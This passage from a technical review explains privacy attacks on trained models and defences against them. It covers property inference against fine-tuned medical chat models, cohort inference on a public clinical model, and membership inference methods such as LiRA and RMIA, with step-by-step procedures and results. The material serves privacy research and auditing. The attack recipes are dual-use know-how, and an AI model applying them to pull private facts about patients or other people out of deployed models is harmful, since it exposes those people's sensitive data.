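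They fine-tuned the targets in two ways. In chat-completion mode, the model learns to predict the whole dialogue, including the patient's description. In question-answering mode, it is given the patient's description but learns to predict only the doctor's answer. This difference matters because most clues to the patient's gender are in the description.

The attacker can query the target and knows its base model, its fine-tuning procedure and the size of its training set. The attacker also has auxiliary dialogues that differ from the target's only in the share of women. In symbols, if $p$ is the patient's gender and $(x, y)$ the dialogue, then

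$$\Pr_{\text{aux}}(x, y \mid p) = \Pr_{\text{target}}(x, y \mid p),$$

while $\Pr_{\text{aux}}(p)$ and $\Pr_{\text{target}}(p)$ may differ. The attacker's female patients therefore describe the same complaints in the same words as the target's, and so do the male patients. The experiments met this condition because both sets of dialogues came from one collection. A real attacker with dialogues from another clinic would have no such assurance.

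The attack on word frequencies works as follows:

1. Draw auxiliary datasets of 6,500 dialogues in which 20%, 30% and so on up to 80% of patients are women, and fine-tune five or six shadow models for each share.
2. Give every shadow model the same openings, such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", and collect about 100,000 generated texts per opening.
3. For each word, calculate the share of texts that contain it.
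4. Keep the words whose frequencies best predict the share of women in the shadow models' training data.
5. Train a regression model to predict the share of women from these frequencies.
6. Measure the same frequencies in the target's generated texts, and give them to the regression model.

As an invented example with only one word, suppose "pregnant" appears in 4% of texts when 30% of the training patients are women, in 6% when half are, and in 8% when 70% are. The three points lie on the line

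$$r = 0.3 + 10\,(\mu - 0.04),$$

where $\mu$ is the word's frequency and $r$ the share of women. If the word appears in 7% of the target's texts, the estimate is $0.3 + 10 \times 0.03 = 0.6$. With 10,000 generated texts, chance alone would typically shift the 7% by about a quarter of a percentage point, and the estimate by about 2.6 points. With 100,000 texts, the error would shrink to about 0.8 points, which helps explain why the attack generates so much text.

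In chat-completion mode, the most useful words for attacking Llama-1 were obvious ones such as "his", "her" and "female". Their frequencies had correlations of about 0.95, positive or negative, with the share of women. In question-answering mode, the strongest correlations were around 0.8, and some of the words were less obvious. For Llama-3, "cigarette" and "squats" became rarer as the share of women rose.

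Huang and colleagues compared this attack with a simpler one that needs no auxiliary data or shadow models. The attacker generates 2,000 texts from the target for each opening and uses GPT-4o to label the patient's gender in each text. The estimate is the percentage of women among patients whose gender is clear. The table gives each attack's error in percentage points, averaged over the three shares of women. An attacker who always answered 50% would have an average error of 13.3 points.

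| Fine-tuning mode | Base model | Word frequencies | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat completion | Llama-1 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Chat completion | Pythia | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Chat completion | Llama-3 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| Question answering | Llama-1 | 8.5 | 17.8 |
| Question answering | Pythia | 13.1 | 26.8 |
| Question answering | Llama-3 | 8.8 | 14.5 |

Counting works better when the model has learned to write the patient's part, and it takes far less computation than training shadow models. With Llama-3, 500 generated texts were enough for an error below two points. Each shadow model took 1.5 to 3 hours to train on two graphics cards, or roughly two to five days for the whole set, before generating any text.

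In question-answering mode, counting did worse than a constant answer because it mostly measured the base model's bias. Before fine-tuning, 64% of the patients Llama-1 generated were women. Fine-tuning on doctors' answers changed this little, so the error was 36.5 points when the true share was 30% but only 1.5 points when it was 70%. Shadow models share the target's bias, so the regression can learn to correct for it, but only if the attacker builds them from the same base model as the target. When Huang and colleagues used shadow models based on Llama-3 to attack Llama-1 in this mode, the errors at 30% and 70% rose from about 7 points to about 20, the same as always answering 50%. In chat-completion mode, the mismatch made little difference.

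Even with the right base model, the shadow attack on Pythia in question-answering mode was hardly better than always answering 50%. The tests may also overstate the attack's accuracy, because the three target shares (30%, 50% and 70%) were all among the seven used to train the shadow models. The regression used decision trees, which tend to predict values seen in training, and in one case the error was exactly zero for all three targets. Suri and Evans had tested their meta-classifiers on shares between those used for training, which is a fairer test of an attacker who doesn't know the true share in advance.

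Huang and colleagues also used counting to estimate what share of 50,000 dialogues concerned mental disorders (5.1%), digestive disorders (12.7%) and childbirth (10.6%). Against Llama-3 in chat-completion mode, the errors were 0.6, 1.8 and 4.6 percentage points. The estimates for childbirth were too low, perhaps because safety training had made the base model avoid the subject. Before fine-tuning, only 0.3% of the texts it generated were about childbirth. Huang and colleagues didn't try the shadow attack on this task because suitable auxiliary data for several properties at once is hard to construct.

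Asking a model directly for the percentage usually failed. Llama-1's answer was within 0.2 percentage points of the true share of digestive disorders, closer than the estimate from counting, but it was the same for all three target models and may have been a lucky guess.

### Which groups of patients trained a clinical model?

Sometimes the attacker already has the data that may have been used to train a model and wants to know which parts the owner used. Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models*, with LORIS, a model that predicts whether a cancer patient will respond to immunotherapy. Anyone can use LORIS on a US government website.

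LORIS is a logistic regression, which calculates a patient's probability of responding, $p$, from features $x_j$ such as age and blood values:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \sum_j w_j x_j.$$

A user can work out a feature's weight by changing only that feature and observing how much the left-hand side changes. An attacker with black-box access can therefore recover the parameters as well, as Pareja Monturiol and colleagues did through the public website.

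The attack covers six public cohorts, or groups of patients from particular studies, with between 35 and 964 patients each. The attacker trains shadow models on different combinations of cohorts, then trains a meta-classifier to predict whether each cohort was in the training set. The meta-classifier can use the model's yes-or-no answers, its probabilities or its parameters. The attack identified the cohorts used to train LORIS with high confidence. In tests on similar models, even the cohort of 35 patients was detectable if the attacker had enough access.

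This attack combines elements of membership inference and property inference. It reveals information about a whole group, but the attacker holds the group's actual records, whereas PropInfer's attacker needs only similar ones. The cohorts here were public, so identifying them harmed nobody. A cohort from a single hospital or a rare-cancer study could be more sensitive, especially if an outsider knows that a particular person took part.

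Averaging the results of repeated cross-validation, as LORIS does, is a common way to make clinical models more stable. The averaged models predicted about as well as models from a single training run but leaked more about their training data. A likely reason is that averaging removes much of the randomness of training, so the parameters depend more predictably on the data.

As a defence, Pareja Monturiol and colleagues replaced each model with an approximation called a tensor train, built only from a coarsened version of the model's outputs. They then scrambled the tensor train's parameters in a way that left its predictions unchanged. Attacks on these parameters did no better than guessing. Attacks on the outputs also became weaker, about as much as they did with the differentially private models the team tested. The tensor trains' predictions were nearly as accurate as those of the original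 models.

### Why differential privacy allows proportions to leak

Record-level differential privacy limits the effect of one record, but changing a dataset's proportions takes many records. A set of 6,500 dialogues with 30% women differs from one with 50% women in 1,300 records. If a training procedure satisfies the definition with parameter $\varepsilon$ (and $\delta = 0$), then for datasets that differ in $k$ records the guarantee weakens to

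$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S].$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $k = 1{,}300$, the factor is $e^{1300}$, so the bound is too loose to rule anything out. To reduce the factor to $e$, the owner would need an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.0008, and the noise required would probably make the model useless.

Differential privacy is supposed to make accurate statistics about groups possible, so it even allows an owner to publish the proportion almost exactly. Suppose a clinic counts the women in its 6,500 records and adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/\varepsilon$, the textbook way to protect a count. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the published number is typically off by one or two. The noise hides whether any one woman is in the records, but the published number still reveals the share of women to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

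Ateniese and colleagues tested this on 70 clustering models of internet traffic, some trained with differential privacy. Models trained on Google traffic were still easy to distinguish from the others in their plots, though the researchers reported no error rates. An owner who wants to hide a proportion can use a privacy definition in which that proportion is the secret, such as attribute privacy, which Suri and Evans mention. But they found that no existing definition clearly separated attacks from the statistical inferences a model is supposed to allow.

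### Defences that target the property

The most direct defence is to change the proportion before training. An owner with 6,500 dialogues, 30% of them from women, can drop 2,600 dialogues from men to get an even split. The model then contains no information about the original share, but the owner loses 40% of the training data and must retrain any model already in use.

In June 2026, Huang, Yadav and colleagues, who also developed PropInfer, proposed a way to protect a finished model. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* uses methods that developers normally apply to make a model helpful or safe. The owner chooses a public target share, such as 50% women, and has the model generate texts from the openings an attacker might use. If too few of the patients in these texts are women, further training favours texts about women. Otherwise, it favours texts about men.

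They tried two training methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of texts, one preferred to the other. With group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), each new text earns a reward of 1 if it moves the current share towards the target and 0 if it doesn't, and training stops when the share is close enough. The table gives the attacks' average errors, in percentage points, against Llama-1 fine-tuned on ChatDoctor. Always answering 50% would give an error of about 13 points.

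| Fine-tuning mode | Attack | No defence | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat completion | Counting | 3.5 | 17.4 | 13.6 |
| Chat completion | Word frequencies | 3.3 | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| Question answering | Counting | 18.1 | 14.8 | 15.0 |
| Question answering | Word frequencies | 10.0 | 13.9 | 28.8 |

In chat-completion mode, the defence made counting useless but only partly stopped the shadow attack. The defence controls how many invented patients are women, and affects individual words only indirectly. On openings it hadn't trained on, the frequency of "her" still correlated at about 0.9 with the true share of women. Counting also worked better on these openings, with an error of 11.7 points against DPO and 7.6 against GRPO.

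Huang and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows about the defence. Such an attacker could apply the same extra training to the shadow models and fit the regression to the new relationship between words and shares. The correlation for "her" suggests that such a relationship exists.

The defence had little effect on the quality of the models' answers. The measure used for ChatDoctor isn't very informative, because the base model scored slightly higher (0.846) than the fine-tuned one (0.841). Accuracy on a second dataset, of medical calculations, is better evidence. Fine-tuning raised it from 17% to 37%, and both versions of the defence kept it at about 37%, while dropping data to balance the property lowered it to 35%. But the defence had little leakage to prevent on this dataset, since the attacks on the undefended model were only slightly better than a constant answer.

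The owner also has to decide which property to hide and choose a target that differs from the truth. In a test with two properties, Huang and colleagues set the target for mental disorders at 5%, when the true share was 5.1%. The defence then made the attack more accurate, reducing its error from 2.9 points to 0.6 with DPO and 1.3 with GRPO.

Naidu (2026), in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, also published in June, proposed a defence for classifiers. It targets the loss test, which infers a model's training group from the group on which it is more accurate. An income classifier trained only on men, for example, tends to do better on men than on women. In fair fine-tuning, the owner trains this model further on data about women, mixed with some of the original data about men so that the model doesn't forget what it learned. The training also penalises the gap in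 what researchers call equalised odds,

$$\Delta_{\text{EO}} = \max_{y}\,\big|q_0(y) - q_1(y)\big|,$$

where $q_a(y)$ is the probability that a person in group $a$ whose true label is $y$ gets a positive prediction. The gap is zero if people with the same true label are equally likely to get a positive prediction in both groups.

Naidu gives the bound

$$\text{Adv} \le \Delta_{\text{EO}} \cdot W,$$

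where $W$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the make-up of the two candidate distributions differs. If the model treats both groups alike, changing the mix of groups doesn't change how often it makes positive predictions among people with the same true label. However, the proof compares one model's predictions on two populations. In Suri and Evans's game, the attacker has to distinguish two models with different training sets, which may differ in ways that this comparison misses. The bound therefore limits one signal that an attacker might use, but doesn't cover every possible attack.

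In the experiments, fair fine-tuning reduced the income classifier's accuracy gap between men and women from 14.3 to 2.5 percentage points, and the gap between white and non-white people from 15.3 to 3.7. Accuracy on the original group fell from 79.6% to 75.7% in the first case and from 79.7% to 71.1% in the second. Differentially private training reduced the gap between men and women only slightly, to between 13.2 and 13.8 points. On a dataset about criminal reoffending, fair fine-tuning increased the gap between Black and white defendants from 2.0 to 3.4 points.

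Most of the improvement came from the added data, although Naidu argues that the fairness penalty protects the model. Fine-tuning on the same mix without the penalty had already reduced the gap between men and women to 4.2 points. Naidu also counts any gap below 10 points as undetectable, but an attacker who trains models on each candidate distribution could look for a lower cut-off. The experiments didn't include such an attacker or a meta-classifier.

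The main results also come from an extreme case, in which the original training set contained only one group. When Naidu varied the share of men in the training set from 50% to 90%, the accuracy gap was at most 1.6 points even without the defence.

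## How do later attacks use shadow models to judge each record separately?

Knowing the make-up of a training set doesn't tell an attacker whether a particular record is in it. The 2017 attack tested for membership with one attack model per class, which judged every record in a class by the same standard. Records differ too much for this to work well. A clear photograph of an aeroplane may get a probability of 0.99 from any good image classifier, even one that didn't train on it. A blurred aeroplane against an odd background may get 0.6 from a classifier that trained on it and 0.1 from one that didn't. An attack that flags every record scoring above 0.9 as a member will flag the clear photograph even when it wasn't in the training set, and miss the blurred one when it was.

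Carlini and colleagues showed how large these differences are by training 1,024 classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-10. For individual pictures, they compared the losses of the models that had trained on the picture with the losses of those that hadn't. Some pictures had a high loss in models that hadn't trained on them and a low loss in models that had, while others had a fairly high loss even in models that had trained on them. A single loss threshold doesn't account for these differences, and it can confidently identify only non-members. The 1% of pictures with the highest loss were always non-members.

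Calibration judges each record separately by comparing the target model's output on that record with shadow models' outputs on it. In 2019, Alexandre Sablayrolles and colleagues gave each record its own threshold, about halfway between the average loss of shadow models that had trained on it and the average loss of those that hadn't. When Carlini and colleagues re-ran this attack on CIFAR-10, it found 1.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That was several times as many as the 2017 attack found, although the 2019 attack's average accuracy was slightly lower.

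### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues developed calibration into LiRA, short for likelihood ratio attack. It treats membership as a choice between two hypotheses, that the target trained on the record and that it didn't. Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks*, trace this view back to work from 2009, before anyone had applied membership inference to neural networks. The attack has four steps:

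1. Train many shadow models on random samples of auxiliary data, half of them with the record and half without it.
2. Ask each shadow model for the probability $p$ of the record's true class, and rescale it to $\phi = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
3. Fit one normal curve to the values from models that trained on the record, and another to the values from models that didn't.
4. Rescale the target's output in the same way, and divide the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second.

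The result is the likelihood ratio,

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of each group. The attack flags the record if $\Lambda$ exceeds a threshold. A classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, says that no other test finds more members at the same false-positive rate. Strictly, the lemma requires the exact distribution of whole trained models, which nobody can compute. LiRA applies it to a single output and assumes that the two curves are normal.

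The rescaling in step 2 makes that assumption reasonable. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and a good model's outputs cluster near those limits. On the new scale, 0.9 becomes 2.2, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9, so differences between very confident outputs stay visible.

Suppose that, for one record, the shadow models that trained on it have a mean of 4 and the others have a mean of 2, and that both groups have a standard deviation of 1. These means correspond to probabilities of about 0.98 and 0.88. The target's score is 3.5, or a probability of 0.97. The ratio is

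$$\Lambda = \frac{e^{-(3.5-4)^2/2}}{e^{-(3.5-2)^2/2}} = e^{1} \approx 2.7,$$

so the score is 2.7 times as likely if the target trained on the record. Now take an easy record for which the two means are 6.1 and 6. If the target's score is 7, its probability for the true class is 0.999, higher than for the first record. But the ratio is only about 1.1, because models that never trained on this record are nearly as confident about it.

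A ratio of 2.7 doesn't make membership likely. The attacker also needs a prior, the chance of membership before seeing the target's output, and combines the two by multiplying odds:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{in} \mid \phi)}{\Pr(\text{out} \mid \phi)} = \Lambda \cdot \frac{\Pr(\text{in})}{\Pr(\text{out})}.$$

If one candidate in a hundred is a member, the odds of membership rise from 1:99 to about 2.7:99, which is still only about a 2.7% chance. The attacker would need a ratio of 99 for even odds, which for this record means a score of about 5.3. Only about 10% of models trained on the record would score that high, along with about one in 2,000 models trained without it.

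### What LiRA found, and what it cost

Carlini and colleagues tested LiRA with 256 shadow models. They chose the shadow training sets so that each picture was in exactly half of them, which let them use the same models for every picture. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.3% and 1.6% for the 2017 attack. At a rate of 0.001%, it still found 2.2% and 11.2%. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by only about four percentage points, to 63.8%.

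They also added the parts of the attack one at a time on CIFAR-10. Setting a separate threshold for each record raised the share of members found from zero to 1.7%, rescaling the scores raised it to 1.9%, and fitting normal curves raised it to 5.6%. The curves help because an attacker who only counts how many shadow models reach a given score can't estimate rates much smaller than one divided by the number of models. With 256 models that limit is about 0.4%, well above the 0.1% rate they were aiming for. A fitted curve extends past the highest score in the sample, but its estimates there depend on the tail being normal. Finally, querying the target with mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each picture raised the share to 8.4%, because the target had trained on such copies too.

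Unusual records were the most exposed. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 pictures with random, mostly wrong labels to a training set of 50,000, and measured the distance between the two groups of shadow models on each picture. The distance was close to zero for ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. It was much larger for the mislabelled ones, because a model is unlikely to predict a wrong label unless it has memorised it.

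The procedure above is the online version of LiRA, which requires the attacker to train new models after choosing a record, or a batch of records, to test. In the offline version, the attacker trains all the shadow models in advance without the record, fits only the second curve, and estimates how often a model that hadn't trained on the record would be at least as confident as the target. For the invented record with a score of 3.5, this would happen about 7% of the time. Carlini and colleagues reported that, with the same number of shadow models, the offline version found at most a fifth fewer members than the online version at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Later teams using the published code got much weaker results from the offline version.

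Both versions require a lot of computation. The attack's performance dropped quickly with fewer than 64 shadow models, because there were too few values to estimate a variance for each record. In that case, Carlini and colleagues recommend estimating one variance for all members and one for all non-members. Training enough shadow models is slow but feasible for small image classifiers. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in a re-examination of LiRA discussed below, needed about 29 hours to train 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10, compared with seven minutes for a single model. Most people don't have the resources to train that many large language models.

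### Fewer shadow models, or none

Reza Shokri, the first author of the 2017 paper, helped to develop a cheaper attack called RMIA (robust membership inference attack). Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2024), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, compare the record with many other records from the same population instead of estimating two curves for it. For a record $x$, the attacker divides the target's probability for the true class, $\Pr(x \mid \theta)$, by the average probability that reference models give, $\Pr(x)$. The attacker does the same for each comparison record $z$, and computes

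$$\text{score}(x) = \Pr_{z}\left(\frac{\Pr(x \mid \theta)/\Pr(x)}{\Pr(z \mid \theta)/\Pr(z)} \ge \gamma\right),$$

the share of comparison records that $x$ beats by a factor of at least $\gamma$.

If the target gives a record 0.97 and the reference models give it 0.88 on average, the first ratio is 1.10. That number means little by itself, because the target may be more confident than the reference models about everything. If 1.10 is higher than the ratio for 95% of the comparison records, the score with $\gamma = 1$ is 0.95. An attacker who flags every record with that score or higher can expect to flag about 5% of non-members. A few reference models are enough, because an average is easier to estimate than a variance. Adding comparison records requires more queries but no more training, and on CIFAR-10, 2,500 of them worked almost as well as 25,000.

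The table gives the results on CIFAR-10. LiRA is offline in the first row and online in the others, while RMIA is offline in every row except the last.

| Reference models | AUC, LiRA | AUC, RMIA | Members found at 0.01% false positives, LiRA | Members found at 0.01% false positives, RMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.532 | 0.686 | 0.48% | 1.19% |
| 2 | 0.640 | 0.701 | 0.76% | 1.71% |
| 4 | 0.670 | 0.710 | 1.38% | 2.91% |
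| 254 | 0.720 | 0.723 | 3.39% | 4.31% |

RMIA clearly outperforms LiRA when the attacker has few models. With 254 models the two attacks are close, and on CIFAR-100 LiRA had the slightly higher AUC (0.915 against 0.910), which doesn't fit Zarifzadeh and colleagues' claim that RMIA beats earlier attacks in every setting. Jebreel and Sánchez cite a later comparison in which LiRA, with enough shadow models, identified substantially more vulnerable records than RMIA at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The choice between them therefore depends mostly on how many models the attacker can train.

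Quantile regression needs no shadow models. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression*, query the target with many records that it didn't train on. They then train one model to predict, from a record's features, the score $q(x)$ that only a small share $\alpha$ of similar non-members would exceed. The attack flags a record if the target's score $s$ is at least $q(x)$. To learn such a limit, the regression minimises the pinball loss,

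$$\max\{\alpha\,(q-s),\ (1-\alpha)(s-q)\}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.001$, the penalty for setting the limit too low is 999 times the penalty for setting it too high by the same amount, so the best prediction is a limit that 99.9% of scores fall below.

The attacker doesn't need to know the target's architecture, because the regression is fitted to the target's own outputs. The attacker also doesn't need to confirm that the records are non-members, because a random sample will contain hardly any members if the training set is a tiny part of the population.

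On ImageNet, where the target had trained on about half a million pictures, the quantile regression attack had a precision of 99.6% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, in a test with equal numbers of members and non-members. This means it found about 28% of members, compared with about 8% for LiRA with eight shadow models. LiRA did better on CIFAR-10, where it found about 1.5% of members and quantile regression found about 0.2%. Bertran and colleagues suggest that 25,000 pictures were too few to learn the limits well. The ImageNet attack took 16 hours of computation, or 128 including the search for good training settings.

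Zarifzadeh and colleagues got a much weaker result when they ran the published code for quantile regression on their own ImageNet models. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, quantile regression found 0.06% of members. RMIA found the same share with one reference model and 0.45% with four. The stricter false-positive rate explains part of the difference from the original result, but probably not all of it.

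### Many shadow models in one

*Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (October 2025) keeps the shadow models but trains them together. It uses a mixture of experts, a network in which several layers each have interchangeable blocks called experts. A route through the network takes one expert from each of these layers, and each route can serve as a shadow model. Four such layers with four experts each give $4^4 = 256$ routes. Because the routes share experts, training one also partly trains others.

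Sharing experts between shadow models creates three problems. In an ordinary mixture of experts, the network learns which expert suits each input, so the attacker couldn't control which records a given route had trained on. The new method assigns every record at random to fixed routes. Routes that share most of their experts also tend to give the same answers, which makes the extra shadow models redundant, so the training penalises similarity between routes. Each route also trains on less data than a separate model would, so the method trains the chosen routes a little longer, on about a tenth of the data, until they memorise roughly as much as the target does.

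For online LiRA on CIFAR-100, training four shared networks took 3.9 hours, compared with 30.7 hours for 128 separate shadow models. The share of members found at a false-positive rate of 1% fell only from 55% to 53%, and with another type of network it fell from 36% to 31%. RMIA performed almost as well with about three quarters less training time. However, the LiRA tests used a false-positive rate ten times the 0.1% that Carlini and colleagues recommended, so they don't show how well shared models reproduce the extreme scores needed for the most confident judgments of membership. The method also needs plenty of auxiliary data, and the attacker has to rebuild the target's architecture as a mixture of experts.

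### LiRA under realistic conditions

In March 2026, Jebreel and Sánchez, with Mona Khalil and Josep Domingo-Ferrer, published *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. They argued that earlier tests had overstated the attack's effectiveness because the target models were overconfident on their training data, researchers had set thresholds using the target's own members and non-members, and half of the candidate records were members. They added that few researchers had checked whether a second run would identify the same records.

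The attacker still had considerable advantages, including 256 shadow models, data from the same distribution as the target's, and the same architecture. An attacker with mismatched data would generally do worse. Each of the 256 models was used as the target in turn, so the results don't depend on the choice of a single target.

They first varied how they trained the target models. They trained one set as in the original LiRA experiments. For the second, they used stronger regularisation, with more varied alterations of the training pictures, more dropout, and a larger penalty on the parameters. For the third, they combined this regularisation with transfer learning, starting from a network already trained on ImageNet and adapting it to the new task. The table shows the results for online LiRA at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with thresholds still set on the target. The loss ratio is the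 average loss on new data divided by the average loss on training data. GTSRB is a collection of traffic-sign photographs.

| Data | Training | Accuracy on new data | Loss ratio | Members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Regularised | 94.1% | 1.88 | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Regularised, transfer | 97.0% | 1.36 | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Original | 69.3% | 10.16 | 15.8% |
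| CIFAR-100 | Regularised | 68.2% | 1.50 | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Regularised, transfer | 83.6% | 1.84 | 2.4% |
| GTSRB | Original | 98.7% | 1.37 | 0.3% |
| GTSRB | Regularised, transfer | 98.9% | 1.01 | 0.1% |
| Purchases | Original | 94.9% | 1.70 | 4.5% |
| Purchases | Regularised | 93.2% | 1.22 | 0.8% |

Accuracy is a poor guide to leakage. The original CIFAR-10 model, for example, was only about six percentage points more accurate on its training pictures than on new ones, but its loss on the training pictures was 71 times lower. It classified most new pictures correctly, but its confidence was much higher on the pictures it had trained on, and LiRA exploits that difference.

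Part of the drop came from the attack's settings. Using shared variances instead of a separate pair for each record raised the share of members found from 2.7% to 3.5% on the regularised CIFAR-10 models, and from 0.5% to 0.8% on the transfer models. If the attacker had picked the better variant each time, regularisation would have reduced that share by about two thirds, and regularisation combined with transfer learning by about nine tenths.

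### Thresholds and base rates

A real attacker can't set a threshold by looking at the target's scores for known members and non-members. Jebreel and Sánchez therefore set each target's threshold to the median of the thresholds that gave the intended false-positive rate on the other 255 models. They then calculated precision for populations in which 10% or 1% of candidates were members. The table gives the average precision on CIFAR-10 at an intended false-positive rate of 0.1%, for both ways of estimating variance.

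| Training | 10% members, separate variances | 10% members, shared variances | 1% members, separate variances | 1% members, shared variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.9% | 91.0% | 51.2% | 48.4% |
| Regularised | 72.8% | 79.2% | 21.6% | 26.6% |
| Regularised, transfer | 37.3% | 48.2% | 5.2% | 7.9% |

Base rates account for much of the decline. Against the original models, if one record in a hundred were a member, precision would have been 51% even with a threshold set on the target itself. Borrowed thresholds were a bigger problem on the regularised models. With separate variances, the actual false-positive rate averaged 0.19% instead of the intended 0.1%, and it was far higher for a few targets. An attacker can avoid most of this problem by using shared variances, which kept the rate at 0.10%.

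The right prior depends on what the attacker already knows. The chance that a random member of the public is in a hospital's training set may be far below 1%, but it could be well above 10% for someone the attacker knows was a patient there.

An attacker can also set a stricter threshold and label fewer records as members. At an intended false-positive rate of 0.001%, with separate variances and 1% of records being members, average precision was 94.7% for the original CIFAR-10 models, 66.5% for the regularised ones and 49.1% with transfer learning. These averages are hard to interpret because each target had only about 25,000 non-members, so a single false positive is a rate of 0.004%. Against a typical transfer model, precision would be 100% with no false positives and about 18% with one. A few targets produced many false positives, and precision calculated from the average error rates would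 be only about 5%. Shared variances again worked better. Against the regularised models, with 10% of records being members, precision was still 96.7%, although the attack found only 0.6% of members.

### Do the same records stand out each time?

An owner might want to run LiRA on a planned model to find the most exposed records and remove or protect them. This works only if the same records are the most exposed when the owner trains the model again. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the whole experiment on CIFAR-10 twelve times, changing only the random choices in training and in the split of data between shadow models.

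At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, any two runs had in common about half of the records that either flagged. The twelve runs together flagged 4,833 records, but only 367 (7.6%) were flagged in every run. When the runs also differed in architecture, training settings or the use of transfer learning, the overlap fell to 2.5%. At the looser false-positive rate of 0.1%, the overlap across the twelve runs with identical settings was 15.2%. Requiring more shadow models to agree before flagging a record hardly helped.

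Agreement across twelve runs is a strict test, because a record that each run had a 90% chance of flagging would be flagged by all twelve only 28% of the time. Agreement between two runs, about 50%, better shows what an owner can expect from repeating an audit once, but it is still too low to treat one run's list as complete.

The order of the records was much more stable than the list of those above the threshold. Jebreel and Sánchez ranked all 50,000 records by the gap between each record's typical likelihood ratio in models trained on it and in models that weren't. The rankings from different runs had an average correlation of 0.835, and two runs shared an average of 330 of their top 500 records (the top 1%). About 70% of the records that dropped out of the top 1% in some run were still in the top 3%, and 90% were in the top 6%. An owner can therefore cover the most exposed records more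 dependably by protecting a larger group, though that group will include many records that are less exposed.

This ranking is useful to an owner or auditor, but it doesn't identify members. It comes entirely from models whose training sets the researchers knew, and it shows which records would be easy to detect if a model trained on them. Jebreel and Sánchez also note that instability between runs doesn't make a particular model safe. If only one run in twelve exposes a record, the owner still exposes it by publishing the model from that run.

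### Regularisation as a defence

Shokri and colleagues had already found that regularisation weakened their attack, but the strongest setting they tried made the purchase model less accurate. The 2026 results are more encouraging because LiRA is a much stronger attack and the loss of accuracy was small. Jebreel and Sánchez describe the protection as free. Accuracy didn't fall on CIFAR-10 or the traffic signs, but regularisation alone lowered it by about one percentage point on CIFAR-100 and almost two on purchases. Transfer learning more than made up the loss on CIFAR-100. But transfer learning protects only the data used to adapt the model, and these tests didn't examine what the network revealed about the pictures from its earlier training.

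Across 41 configurations, models with higher loss ratios were generally easier to attack, so a model's owner can roughly estimate the risk without training any shadow models. The ratio is less useful for comparing models trained on different kinds of data. The original purchase model had a ratio of 1.70 and leaked 4.5% of its members, while the regularised CIFAR-10 model had a higher ratio and leaked less.

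Jebreel and Sánchez tested one attack on small classifiers and reported averages over all records, which can hide a high risk to a few people whose data is unusual. That isn't enough to support their suggestion that differential privacy may be unnecessary for models that generalise well enough. Gaucher and colleagues describe earlier work by Matthew Jagielski, Jonathan Ullman and Alina Oprea, who found that some records are far easier to detect than others and concluded that an audit should concentrate on the easiest. Regularisation lowers the average risk, but only a formal guarantee such as differential privacy limits the risk to the most exposed person.

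## Does the approach work on large language models?

LiRA's strongest results came from small image classifiers, which researchers can train by the hundred. Early attempts to use shadow models on text had mixed results. Song and Shmatikov's audit identified every speaker whose talks had been used to train a translation model, but another team found at about the same time that shadow models were of little use for telling whether a single sentence was in the training data.

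### An early warning from machine translation

In *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Hisamoto, Post and Duh (2019) trained a German–English translation model on 10.1 million sentence pairs. The attacker had a German sentence and its reference translation, could ask the translation model to translate the German once, and had to decide whether the pair was in the training set. To train shadow models, the attacker had about 5.6 million of that model's training pairs, but none of the pairs being tested. Members and non-members came from the same collections after random shuffling, so the attacker couldn't tell them apart by subject.

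Even with this advantage, the attacks did little better than guessing on single sentences and only somewhat better on groups of sentences. Hisamoto and colleagues concluded that simple shadow-model attacks that work on classifiers don't carry over to models that generate sequences.

The 2019 audit did so much better partly because its auditor learned the rank of every true word, while Hisamoto's attacker saw only the finished translation. A translation that differs from the reference proves little, because most sentences have many good translations, and a match may only mean that the sentence is easy. A classifier with 100 classes can report 100 probabilities, but a translation model can't list a probability for every possible sentence. Hisamoto and colleagues also tried giving the attacker the target model's score for its own translation, but this single number was far less useful than a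 classifier's full list.

The audit also made one judgment per person rather than per sentence, and the average TED talk gave it about 117 sentences to work with. Its target model trained on much less text too. Three hundred talks of that length contain about 35,000 sentences, and the later target trained on nearly 300 times as much. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much each difference mattered.

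### Why size is an obstacle

Each shadow model requires its own training run. Developers often train a language model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. A model with ten times as many parameters then needs ten times as much text and about 100 times as much computation. An attacker who wants 128 shadow models has to repeat that computation 128 times. The attacker also needs data similar to the target model's training data, which many developers don't disclose.

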